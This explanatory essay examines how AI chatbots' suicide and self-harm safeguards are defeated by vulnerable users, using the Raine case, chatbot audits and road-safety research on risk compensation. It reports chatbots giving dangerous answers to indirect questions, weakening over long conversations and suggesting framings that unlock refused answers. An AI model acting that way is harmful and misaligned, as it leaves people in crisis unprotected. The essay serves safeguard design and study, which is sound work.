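# Designing AI safeguards for users who deliberately defeat them

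## What it means for a vulnerable user to defeat a safeguard

A safeguard is any feature of a product or service meant to prevent or reduce harm to its user or others. AI chatbots have several, including some for users who may harm themselves. Some of these users try to defeat the safeguards meant to protect them. This is awkward for designers, because designers of most protective features can assume the user wants the protection or at least doesn't mind it.

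Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025 at 16. He had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, first for homework and later to talk about his mental health (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August 2025. According to their suit, the conversations began in September 2024, about seven months before he died, while OpenAI says he used ChatGPT for roughly nine months (Silberling, 2025, *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*). In a November court filing, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (Claims Journal, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*). Arshad reports that OpenAI's systems also flagged 377 messages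 as self-harm content. If these figures are right, detection and referral both worked at least some of the time, but the conversations continued. OpenAI says Raine got around its protections, which his family disputes.

### The layers of a chatbot's protection

Defense in depth means using several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail. Each safeguard in such an arrangement is a layer. OpenAI used the term for ChatGPT in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post that it published on the day the Raines sued. The usual layers are these:

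- Model training teaches the chatbot itself to refuse instructions for self-harm and to respond with sympathy and a pointer toward help.
- Classifiers, which are separate models that read messages and flag or block those they judge dangerous, can stop an answer that the training failed to prevent.
- Crisis resources are the helplines and services that appear in the chatbot's reply or in a banner on the screen, such as the 988 line in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom.
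- Account-level signals carry signs of risk from one conversation into the next, as do the short "safety summaries" in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).
- Human reviewers with special training read conversations that the automated systems have flagged and decide whether anyone outside should hear of them.
- Outside contacts are people who receive an alert, either the parents of a teenager with a linked account or, under the scheme in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a friend or relative whom an adult user has named in advance.

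Several of these layers are newer than the Raine case. In August 2025 OpenAI described human review only for users who seemed to be planning to harm other people. Parental controls arrived that September, and Trusted Contact and the public account of the safety summaries came in May 2026. Raine therefore had fewer safeguards than a teenager would have today, mostly the model's training, the classifiers and the referrals to helplines.

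The layers also do different jobs. Training and classifiers keep dangerous information from the user, while reviewers and outside contacts involve another person. A user may defeat one kind of safeguard without defeating the other. For example, someone who gets an answer the model should have withheld can still trigger an alert to a parent, as long as the alert doesn't depend on the same interpretation of the same message.

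### How many people are at risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on October 27, estimated that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. Platformer, a technology newsletter, applied the 0.15% estimate to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people a week. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). That post gave no new estimate of the share, but if it was still 0.15%, the count would have been about 1.35 million. Researchers still rely on the October figure, and *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues,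 2026) cited it in November 2026.

OpenAI warned that its estimate could change materially as its methods did. At-risk users are rare, which makes them hard to count and also limits what a classifier can do. If 150 of 100,000 users are at risk, a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 135 people who are at risk and about 1,000 who are not. Roughly one flagged user in eight would be at risk. The company can make the detector stricter and miss more people in danger, or looser and show crisis messages to many people who don't need them. Human review partly addresses this, since a reviewer can throw out false alarms before they reach a parent or friend.

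OpenAI's 0.15% estimate covers explicit indicators, and a person who hides the reason for a question may leave none. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), an evaluation of how language models handle mental health crises, points out that people in crisis often look for dangerous information in indirect, factual terms. The models it tested failed to recognize that such questions were sensitive and gave neutral answers, or even instructions. The estimate may therefore be too low, though false alarms push it up. It does not measure how many people at risk try to get past a safeguard.

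### Circumvention and its neighbors

A vulnerable user is one whose age, illness or distress raises the risk of harm or impairs judgment about it. A 14-year-old qualifies by age alone. An adult in distress may qualify one week and not the next, so a setting fixed when the account was opened cannot reliably record vulnerability.

Circumvention means deliberately acting to stop a known safeguard from working. It can be within the rules. For example, ChatGPT lets users remove their Trusted Contact at any time, but a man who does so so that nobody will hear about his next conversation has still circumvented a safeguard. People can also act knowingly and deliberately while illness distorts their reasons, so calling an act circumvention doesn't settle whether the person is to blame.

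In many failures that look like circumvention, the user did not know about the safeguard or did not intend to defeat it. Some of these failures are system errors. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT had sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was. A user who asks a direct question and gets a dangerous answer has not defeated a safeguard. A person in distress may also ask indirectly, out of shame or because that is how people look things up, and a model that misses the meaning has still made an error.

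Ordinary misuse means using a product against its instructions without trying to defeat a safeguard. For example, Anthropic tells users that its chatbot Claude is no substitute for professional advice or medical care, but people still rely on chatbots as therapists. In product safety, this is called foreseeable misuse because the maker could reasonably have expected it.

Safeguards can also weaken gradually over a long conversation, as OpenAI has admitted about ChatGPT. A user who keeps talking, without ever trying to get around them, may end up with answers that the chatbot would have refused at the start.

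Risk compensation, which means taking more risk because one feels better protected, is nearly the reverse of circumvention, because the person relies on the safeguard instead of trying to get past it. A cyclist who rides faster because of a helmet keeps the helmet on. Similarly, a user may go further into a dark subject because they trust the chatbot to step in if things get serious.

It is hardest to say whether a user has defeated a safeguard when the user simply refuses help. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused each recommendation of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject. Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. Claude Opus 5.5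 kept recommending outside help through an average of 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. In all five product lines where the researchers could compare two versions, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner. Recommending help and asking about the user's safety did not always go together. The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply during the refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never asked about it once the subject had changed. The researchers tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add, so the apps may behave differently.

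Some chatbots stop making referrals after one polite "no." A user who declines has not attacked the safeguard, because a referral is an offer and the chatbot has already made it. Nepal and colleagues consider at least an initial refusal an expected response in a crisis, and the chatbot's maker decides whether it raises the matter again. Someone who declines only to stop the referrals comes closer to circumvention, but that motive would seldom be clear from a transcript.

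### How a vulnerable user differs from an attacker

Vulnerable users have a different aim from the malicious attacker security engineers usually have in mind, who wants to use the system against other people or prove that its defenses can be broken. Varadarajan and colleagues analyzed Reddit posts about AI and mental distress, then surveyed 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had sought emotional support from AI. Most already had clinical care. Their most common reason for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden others. Those who had thought about suicide in the past year reported more reliance on AI, and more AI behavior that facilitated harm, than those who had not.

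The more severe the respondents' clinical condition, the less they wanted the chatbot to escalate a crisis. This matters for layered design because the people with the most to gain from an outside contact may be the ones who least want it. Their reasons can be ordinary, such as keeping a conversation private or sparing their family. The survey measured preferences among people who already used AI for support, so it cannot show how many of them act on those preferences.

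Because their aims differ, attackers and vulnerable users need different responses. In August 2025 OpenAI sent users who were planning to harm others to reviewers, who could ban them and, if the threat was imminent, refer them to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. A ban removes the threat an attacker poses, but it cuts a person in crisis off from what may be their only conversation. *Between Help and Harm* warns that a paywall or usage cap that interrupts such a person midway can deepen their distress, and a ban would presumably do the same.

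Vulnerable users are probably also less skilled than attackers at defeating safeguards. Attackers can be experts, trade techniques and automate their attempts, while most people in crisis have only ordinary language. This difference is inferred rather than measured, and safeguards can fail even with unskilled users, because the indirect questions that the models mishandled took no skill to ask.

Attackers and vulnerable users persist for different reasons. An attacker keeps trying until something works and can open a new account after a block. A vulnerable user may come back every day for months, mostly for companionship or for help with something unrelated, as Raine first did with homework. This long contact gives a safeguard many chances to fail, but it also gives the company months of history under one account, which account-level signals depend on.

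The user's ambivalence matters most for design. Unlike an attacker, a person in a suicidal crisis may want the safeguard to hold even while wanting to defeat it. Claims Journal reported that, according to OpenAI's filing, Raine told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life. Clinicians also recognize a pattern called help negation, in which people with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help. Nepal and colleagues expect refusal or ambivalence to be common in a crisis, and in one sentence their simulated user declined the helpline and asked to keep talking.

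A barrier that anyone can get past with moderate effort does little to stop a determined attacker, but it might do a good deal to protect an ambivalent user. Ambivalence also leaves room for persuasion, which chatbots hardly attempt. Of the 8,818 replies in the audit that urged outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was keeping the user from seeking it.

### Four test cases

Suppose a novelist asks for help with a chapter in which a character dies by suicide, and truthfully explains that it is for a novel. This is not circumvention, since a safeguard needs true context to work properly. The novelist may still see a crisis banner, because Anthropic's classifier flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as apparent suicidal thoughts, but a banner is a minor inconvenience for a working writer.

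But if the chatbot withholds a dangerous detail and the novelist tries to get it by other means, that is circumvention, even though the aim is innocent and the novelist may not be vulnerable. Someone writing a real novel may also be in real distress. A designer can avoid some of this difficulty by making the chatbot's response depend less on the user's purpose. Under OpenAI's safe completions training method, the model may give a partial or high-level answer instead of unsafe detail, and a chapter can usually do without that detail.

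A person in crisis who claims to be writing a novel is the central case. The user knows about the safeguard and lies to stop it from working. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI's lawyers say Raine disguised his intentions to get past warnings, and that his family gives a different account. This person's message may match an honest novelist's word for word. When it does, a classifier that reads one message at a time can't tell the two users apart, because only facts outside the message distinguish them.

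Earlier messages can sometimes reveal a user's distress. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that its work on context had improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm tests by 50% within long single conversations and by 39% across separate conversations. It did not publish the success rates, so the share of failures that remains is unknown. This method cannot help when a person has not disclosed distress before, or has done so only on a different service.

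A user can circumvent only the safeguards they know about. Anthropic requires Claude.ai users to affirm that they are at least 18, flags accounts whose owners mention being younger, and disables those it confirms belong to minors. A 15-year-old who falsely affirms this knows there is an age limit and acts to get past it, so they have circumvented it. But they may not know that an adult account also lacks other protections, such as alerts to a parent, and in that case they have not circumvented those. The teenager may also have lied a year before any crisis, when they only wanted help with an essay.

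A company can rely less on the age a user states. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a planned system that estimates whether a user is under 18 and defaults to the more protected version when the estimate is uncertain. Adults it misclassifies then have to verify their age, so they bear some of the burden created by teenagers who lie about theirs.

In the last case, a chatbot declines a request but suggests a framing under which it would answer, and the user accepts. If the user only agrees to a change of approach, perhaps without realizing that a safeguard was involved, the failure is an error in the product. If the user affirms something false because the chatbot has made clear that this will unlock the answer, both conditions for circumvention are met. Even then, the idea and the skill came from the chatbot, and an ambivalent person who might have stopped at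 the refusal got a reason to continue. The Raine family's attorney made a related complaint, quoted in Claims Journal, that OpenAI's defense faults Adam for engaging with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act." Designers would have to fix this problem almost entirely through the model's training, because a refusal doesn't protect users if it comes with directions for getting around it.

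## Risk compensation: do protected people take more risks?

A safeguard can also protect people less than expected when nobody tries to defeat it, because protected people may take more risks. If people with better brakes drive faster, they lose some of the added safety. James Hedlund, who surveyed the research in a lecture published in 2000, wrote of people who "use up" additional safety through riskier actions. The offset is the share of a safeguard's expected benefit lost this way. An offset of 10% would hardly weaken the case for a safeguard, but one above 100% would mean the safeguard does harm.

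Most of the evidence comes from studies of road safety. Governments count road deaths carefully and introduced similar measures at different times in different places, so researchers can compare the results.

### Peltzman and Wilde

In 1966 the United States issued its first car safety regulations, which required seat belts and other protective equipment. The economist Sam Peltzman thought they might have changed how people drove. Drivers want to survive a trip, but they also want to arrive early or enjoy the speed, which Peltzman called "driving intensity." More intensity means a higher chance of dying, but protective equipment reduces that added risk by making a crash at a given speed less deadly. Peltzman's theory predicts that drivers will then choose more intensity, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls. They drive somewhat faster but may still be safer than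 before.

Peltzman tested the idea on US accident data from 1947 to 1972, using the years before the regulations to project what would have happened without them. He found no effect on the overall death rate, according to Vrolix's (2006) literature review, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. Some of the burden had moved from drivers to pedestrians, and crashes that damaged property had increased. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) called the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

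Other economists soon found a smaller offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the benefits of the safety equipment far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. Peltzman later called his study "a primitive piece of work" in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He still holds to the theory and says his critics dispute only the size of the response in particular cases.

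The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further with his theory of risk homeostasis, in which each person has a target level of risk and keeps comparing it with the risk they feel, as a thermostat compares a room's temperature with its setting. When a safety measure makes driving feel less dangerous, drivers speed up or pay less attention until they feel as much at risk as before. The usual example is Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply while the change made drivers nervous, but accident rates returned to their earlier levels within about a year.

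Wilde therefore had little faith in measures that promote a single safe act. In the ILO Encyclopaedia, he recommended that incentive programs reward people for having no accidents rather than for wearing a seat belt, because people who wear the belt may take less care in other ways.

In both theories, drivers take more risk after a safety improvement, but the theories differ on how much more. Peltzman's driver speeds up until going any faster isn't worth the added danger, and may end up much safer than before or hardly safer at all. Wilde's driver keeps taking more risk until the danger is back to its old level. If Wilde is right, seat belts and better roads cannot permanently reduce deaths unless they also change how much risk people will accept.

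Evans rejected Wilde's theory outright in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991). US deaths per mile traveled were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, and more than nine times as high on some rural roads as on urban interstate highways. Wilde's claim concerns risk per hour, but Evans argued that no reasonable conversion from miles to hours could remove gaps that large. A fall in Americans' target level of risk could explain the change between 1921 and 1988, but nobody can check this because Wilde never explained how to measure the target. It is also hard to see why one driver would have such different targets on two roads.

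### Measuring the offset

Evans also supplied a simple way to record how much people's behavior changes the result of a safety measure:

actual effect = (1 + f) × expected effect

The expected effect is what engineers predict if nobody changes their behavior, and f stands for how road users respond. Suppose engineers expect a measure to prevent 100 of a country's 1,000 annual road deaths.

| Value of f | Deaths prevented | Meaning |
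|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1 + 0) × 100 = 100 | The measure works as engineers expected |
| −0.3 | (1 − 0.3) × 100 = 70 | Riskier behavior removes 30% of the benefit |
| −1 | (1 − 1) × 100 = 0 | Riskier behavior removes the whole benefit |
| −1.5 | (1 − 1.5) × 100 = −50 | Fifty more people die than before |

A negative f is an offset of the same size, so an f of −0.3 is an offset of 30%. A positive f means that people become more careful and the measure works better than expected.

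Evans thought the data too uncertain to give most real measures an exact f, so he sorted them into ranges. Steel beams inside car doors have an f very close to 0, because most drivers don't know the beams are there. Studded winter tires have an f between 0 and −1. Swedish drivers with studded tires took a curve faster than drivers without them, but not fast enough to use up all the extra grip.

Evans and a colleague ran an experiment in which drivers waiting at a crossing judged the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. When they drove a car with stronger acceleration, they had an extra half second of safety margin, but they used up about three-quarters of it by accepting gaps 0.37 seconds shorter.

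Evans put driver education and compulsory vehicle inspections at −1 because nobody had shown that they reduced crashes. His clearest case below −1 was the painted pedestrian crosswalk. Over five years, cars hit 177 people in 400 painted crosswalks and 31 in 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crosswalks, but the risk there was still about twice as high after adjusting for that. Evans suspected that the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful.

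Researchers usually estimate f from the gap between the expected and actual results, but that gap can have other causes. The engineers may have been too optimistic, or people may not know how to use the device. Evans avoided the term "risk compensation" partly because it implies a cause before anyone has established one.

### Seat belt laws

Drivers who feel safer in seat belts might drive less carefully, but their own injuries would understate the effect because the belts protect them in crashes. Researchers therefore look at pedestrians and cyclists, whom drivers' seat belts don't protect. If more of them die when more drivers buckle up, careless driving is a likely reason.

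Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, applied this test to all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They had data on how many people wore belts, so they could separate a law's effect on belt use from the effect of belt use on deaths. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, which can make belts appear to cause deaths. Cohen and Einav avoided this bias by using only the changes in belt use that the laws caused.

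A primary law, which lets police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. A secondary law, which lets police fine only drivers they have stopped for something else, raised it by about 11 points. Each additional point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year, and deaths among people outside cars did not change significantly. Cohen and Einav reproduced some earlier findings of compensation, but the effect disappeared when they accounted for people's tendency to buckle up in dangerous conditions.

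They estimate that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's estimate of 5,536. If riskier driving explained the gap, deaths outside cars should have risen too. Another possible explanation is that the first people to obey the laws were cautious and so had fewer fatal crashes to prevent.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019, by which time 21 more states had upgraded from secondary to primary laws. It also used newer statistical methods that let a law's effect vary between states and grow over time. Primary laws were associated with a 5 to 9 percent fall in deaths among people in vehicles. The estimated effect of secondary laws was smaller and varied with the choice of model. In the main analyses, neither kind of law had a significant effect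 on deaths among people outside vehicles.

A few alternative versions of the analysis gave different results, so a small offset remains possible. When Anderson and colleagues used the logarithm of the death rate, primary laws were associated with more deaths outside vehicles up to 1997, but the result was no longer significant once they added the later years. When they gave populous states more weight, upgrading from a secondary to a primary law was associated with more such deaths in three of four versions. Another version showed a rise under secondary laws.

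Deaths outside cars would have to rise by a large percentage to cancel the lives saved inside them. In Cohen and Einav's data, about 35,000 people inside cars and 5,000 outside them died each year. A 5% fall in deaths inside cars would save 1,750 people, so deaths outside would have to rise by 35% to offset it. Even the older studies that found compensation reported much smaller increases. Vrolix describes Harvey and Durbin's study of the 1983 British seat belt law, which found that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin did not rule out other causes for the increases.

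Some people do take more risks when they wear a seat belt. In a Dutch experiment on a 105-kilometer freeway route, people who normally drove without a belt went faster when researchers made them wear one, and a follow-up found that new wearers also tended to follow other cars more closely. Across a population, though, f for seat belts seems to be close to zero. Evans put it between −0.1 and 0.2, and suggested that fastening a belt may remind some drivers that they could crash.

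### Antilock brakes

Antilock brakes stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. They worked very well on test tracks, and a German study predicted that fitting them to every car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent.

Researchers in Munich tested Wilde's theory with taxis. They randomly assigned drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes, so careful drivers could not choose the safer car. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studies of driving behavior and attitudes from 1985 and 1986. The taxis with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, took curves more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. The researchers identified six ways drivers had compensated, including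 paying less attention because they felt safer.

If the brakes were expected to reduce crashes by 10 to 15 percent and had no effect, f was about −1 for the number of crashes. Evans thought the brakes had still reduced harm, because the crashes they seemed to cause were milder than those they prevented. But Vrolix reports that a further year of accident records showed no difference in severity. The trial is therefore some of the best evidence for Wilde's theory, but its drivers were professionals who learned what their brakes could do by driving all day.

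Ordinary drivers may respond less. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) lent people instrumented cars for two months, one with antilock brakes working and one without. The brakes had no significant effect on speed, acceleration, following distance or lane changes. A 1998 US telephone survey found that many drivers did not know what antilock brakes did or whether their car had them. But in a Canadian test-track experiment, people drove faster after the researchers showed them how much control the brakes gave. Drivers may need to learn what a safeguard does before they can compensate for it.

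*The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) used American crash records to study antilock brakes for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety agency. The Federal Register's summary, *Technical Report on the Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars* (2009), reports that the brakes had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. Fatal collisions with pedestrians fell by 13%, but fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 9%. Nonfatal crashes fell by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks, according to Consumer Reports' *Government study confirms ABS effectiveness, but mysteries linger* (2009).

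Either compensation or confusion could explain why cars ran off the road. The telephone survey found that drivers often misunderstood what they felt through the pedal when the brakes engaged, and some reacted in potentially dangerous ways. Being able to steer during a panic stop also makes it possible to steer off the road. An f near −1 in the crash records therefore doesn't show that drivers had become reckless.

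### Helmets and face coverings

Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, tested whether a helmet affects risk-taking in a task where it offers no protection. They told 80 adults that their eye movements would be tracked, and attached the tracker to a bicycle helmet for 39 and a baseball cap for 41. Each person then inflated balloons on a screen, earning imaginary money with every pump and losing it if the balloon burst. The helmet group averaged 40.4 pumps on balloons that did not burst, and the cap group averaged 31.1. The helmet group also scored higher on a questionnaire about seeking thrills and new experiences.

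This is a fairly large difference, but it comes from a computer game in which nobody could get hurt. It is also weak evidence about cycling, where people know why they are wearing the helmet. In a Norwegian experiment that Gamble and Walker discuss, regular helmet users rode downhill more slowly without their helmets, while people who did not usually wear one didn't speed up when they put one on. A systematic review found little to no support for the idea that helmets lead cyclists to take more risks.

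Surveys of riders on the road often find that those who wear helmets take fewer risks. *Unhelmeted Riding, Drunk Riding, and Unlicensed Riding among Motorcyclists* reports that in Taiwan, motorcyclists without helmets were more likely than helmeted riders to be drunk or unlicensed. This difference mostly reflects which riders choose to wear helmets. A careful rider could become slightly less careful in a helmet and still ride more safely than someone who refuses to wear one, so the comparison cannot rule out risk compensation.

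Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization warned that masks could give people a false sense of security and lead them to neglect hand washing. *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (Mantzari et al., 2020) found six randomized trials of masks that had also measured hand hygiene, covering 2,042 households, student residences and tents of pilgrims to Mecca. People in the mask groups did not wash their hands less in any of the trials, and in two they reported washing them more. But the trials were not designed to look for risk compensation, and some gave people soap or sanitizer along with the masks. None measured how close people stood to each other.

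*People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a later study of distance, did find that people come nearer to someone wearing a mask, but that any compensation is at best partial. A mask can therefore change one precaution without changing another, so a trial that measures only hand washing will miss a change in distance.

### Child-resistant caps

In the early 1970s the United States began to require child-resistant packaging for aspirin and many other medicines. The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued in *The Lulling Effect* (1984) that the safety caps had made parents less careful. He found no clear fall in aspirin poisonings beyond the existing trend, and a rise in poisonings from other painkillers that the rules did not yet cover. He suggested that parents who trusted the caps had become careless about where they kept medicines in general. Some also left the caps off because they were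 a nuisance to open.

Parents can compensate for a child-resistant cap by closing it but leaving the bottle on the kitchen table, or they can remove the safeguard altogether by leaving the cap off. Either could end in a poisoning, so a count of poisonings would not show which had happened.

Later evidence on deaths was much more favorable. In a 1996 paper in the medical journal JAMA, Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, studied children under five and oral prescription medicines. After adjusting for medicine use and the long-term decline in accidental deaths, he estimated that the packaging had cut the death rate by up to 45%, or about 24 deaths a year. Viscusi and Rodgers studied different medicines and outcomes, so parents may well have relaxed somewhat even though the caps saved many lives.

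### Whether to bury the theory

Mantzari and colleagues wanted to abandon the idea of risk compensation because people kept using it to delay measures that work. They quoted an earlier writer who had called it a dead horse. Besides evidence on helmets, they cited systematic reviews of circumcision and preventive drugs for HIV, and of the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. None of these reviews found good evidence that protected people took more risks, and people who had received the HPV vaccine were less likely to have unprotected sex.

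They also noted that observational studies report compensation more often than experiments do. In an observational study, a difference between people can easily look like a change in behavior, as the seat belt research showed. But experiments can miss compensation. Some trials of the HIV drugs compared them with a placebo, and participants who don't know which pill they are taking have no reason to behave differently from one another. If everyone in such a trial took slightly more risks, the two groups would still look the same.

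*People interact closer when a face mask is worn* argues that the debate has confused risk compensation with risk homeostasis. Compensation requires only that a protective act leads to some riskier behavior, while homeostasis requires people to aim for a fixed level of risk. Mantzari and colleagues defined the two as the same, which makes compensation easier to reject. But they accepted that partial compensation might occur under some conditions, and that the question remained contested in road safety. Their main claim was that compensation does not cancel a measure's benefits across a population.

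The evidence mostly supports them on that point, with antilock brakes as the main exception, but it does not support dropping the question. *Give PrEP a chance*, which also argues for moving on from risk compensation in HIV prevention, distinguishes it from disinhibition, in which people stop restraining themselves because they no longer care about the risk. Researchers will still need a term for relaxing because one feels protected, and a way to predict when people will do it.

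### When people compensate

Hedlund proposed four conditions that make compensation more likely, which Vrolix sets out in detail:

- The person notices the safeguard. Drivers cannot respond to a beam inside the door if they don't know about it.
- The safeguard affects the person, by making the task easier or by making them feel safer.
- The person has a motive to change. A taxi driver who earns more by finishing trips sooner has one every day.
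- The person is free to change. Drivers can choose their speed because police enforce most traffic laws loosely, but a worker under close supervision may have no such choice.

The conditions explain much of the difference between brakes and belts. A driver feels better brakes at every stop and can use them to go faster. A belt feels the same whether or not it would save the driver's life, and most drivers never learn whether it would. Evans likewise noticed that drivers tended to offset improvements in crash avoidance, such as better brakes and tires, by taking more risks, but responded little to crash protection, which only makes a crash less deadly. He also knew of no measurable response to a safety change that was invisible to road users.

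Gamble and Walker's experiment challenges the first condition, because their participants took more risks without thinking of the helmet as safety equipment. It seems reasonable to keep the condition for practical purposes until someone finds the same effect outside a laboratory.

People also differ in their motives, so an average offset near zero could hide a large one in a small group. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) matched Israeli police records for 2018 to 2.6 million cars, grouped into 6,318 models. Models with systems that warn drivers when they leave their lane, get too close to the car ahead or approach a pedestrian received roughly 11 to 14 percent more speeding tickets, depending on the system. But when the researchers used parking tickets as a sign of how readily a model's drivers broke rules, the link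 appeared only among drivers prone to violations. The data describe car models rather than individual drivers, so people who like to speed may have bought better-equipped cars.

### Why the theory fits circumvention poorly

A person who gets around a chatbot's safeguard removes a protection, whereas risk compensation means keeping the protection and taking more risks because of it. Cohen and Einav's method helps to separate the two, because they measured how many people wore seat belts and then how much good the belts did. Circumvention is like unbuckling, which lowers the rate of belt use but doesn't show whether people who stay buckled drive faster.

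Suppose a chatbot safeguard would prevent 100 cases of serious harm a year if no user defeated it or changed their behavior. If users defeat it in 20 of those cases, it prevents 80. It might also prevent 80 if nobody defeats it but users take more risks because they trust it (f = −0.2). A company that saw only the total could not tell which had happened, but the two problems call for different responses. Explaining the safeguard's limits might help users who trust it too much, but it would not stop someone who already wants to defeat it, and it could show them how.

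The motive is also different. In Peltzman's theory, people accept some danger to get something they want, such as speed. A person in a suicidal crisis may be seeking the danger itself, at least part of the time. Evans quotes another researcher who listed suicidal people among the very few road users who deliberately choose a greater chance of a collision. Neither a target level of risk nor a trade between safety and convenience describes such a person well. Disinhibition probably better describes someone in a crisis who stops caring about the consequences.

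The evidence on seat belts and brakes gives little reason to weaken a chatbot's safeguards for fear of making people in crisis more reckless. But it doesn't show how many users would defeat a safeguard that blocked something they wanted, because an f near zero for seat belts means only that belted people drive much as they did before.

### Who might relax around a chatbot

A vulnerable user could still compensate at other times. Someone who has seen a chatbot respond to distress with a helpline may take a conversation further into dark subjects or put off telling a friend. Hedlund's conditions would all hold, because the user has noticed the safeguard, feels safer because of it, wants to keep talking and is free to do so. Many people who seek emotional support from AI do so to avoid burdening others, which gives them another reason to delay telling a friend.

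*Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* makes a similar argument about search engines that look for signs of illness in people's searches. If users know about the screening, they may assume that the company will warn them when they need a doctor, and not go even when they think they should. Only about 16% of users had searched for their symptoms before a diagnosis, so many would never get a warning. The paper predicts this behavior but doesn't measure how many users would become less careful. The prediction applies readily to a chatbot that offers to notice when someone is in danger.

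Ordinary users probably have less to compensate for, because most never see a crisis message and few will know that a classifier is reading what they write. They may rely more on a chatbot's health advice after hearing that its maker has improved its safety, but a general impression of safety is a weaker signal than what a driver feels through a brake pedal. As with the Israeli drivers, it would make sense to look for the effect first in people who already take risks, such as those who use a chatbot in place of treatment.

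Parents fit the theory much better. A parent who links a teenager's account and turns on alerts knows about the safeguard and probably worries less afterward. Checking on a teenager takes time and can start arguments, so the parent has a motive to do less of it, and nobody will stop them. As with Viscusi's painkillers, the harm might appear where the safeguard doesn't apply. ChatGPT's alerts cover only ChatGPT, but a reassured parent may also pay less attention to a teenager's other apps, or to mood changes unrelated to screens. The record of child-resistant packaging suggests that alerts could still be worth having. A company can reduce the danger by telling parents plainly what the alerts will miss.

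Developers may also take more risks when they feel protected. A team that builds a companion app on another company's model may assume that the model's training already covers self-harm, and skip its own safeguards to save money. An update to the model can also make that assumption wrong. Nepal and colleagues compared versions of the same chatbots and found that the newer ones stopped recommending outside help sooner, so a developer who relied on the older version to keep recommending help could have lost some protection by upgrading.

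A company that adds a new layer of safeguards may be tempted to loosen an old one. Suppose a model's training blocks 900 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, and the company adds a classifier that catches 80% of the remaining 100. Only 20 should now get through, so the expected benefit is 80. The company then relaxes the training to reduce needless refusals, and it blocks only 850. If the classifier still catches 80% of the rest, 30 get through, so the actual benefit is 70 and f is −0.125. The classifier's benefit would disappear entirely if the company relaxed the training until it blocked only half of all dangerous requests. Moderate relaxation therefore does limited damage, provided the classifier catches the additional requests as reliably as the others.

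These applications to chatbots are inferences from Hedlund's conditions, but companies could test them. Seat belt researchers learned most from people the belts could not protect, because any change in their deaths had to come from how others drove. A study of parental alerts could likewise measure something the alerts cannot affect directly, such as how often parents ask about a teenager's other apps. A company could offer the alerts to a random group of families a few months before the rest and survey both groups in the meantime. To study its own teams, it would only need to record how often each layer fails before and after it adds another.

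## Passive and active protection, and why people disable safety devices

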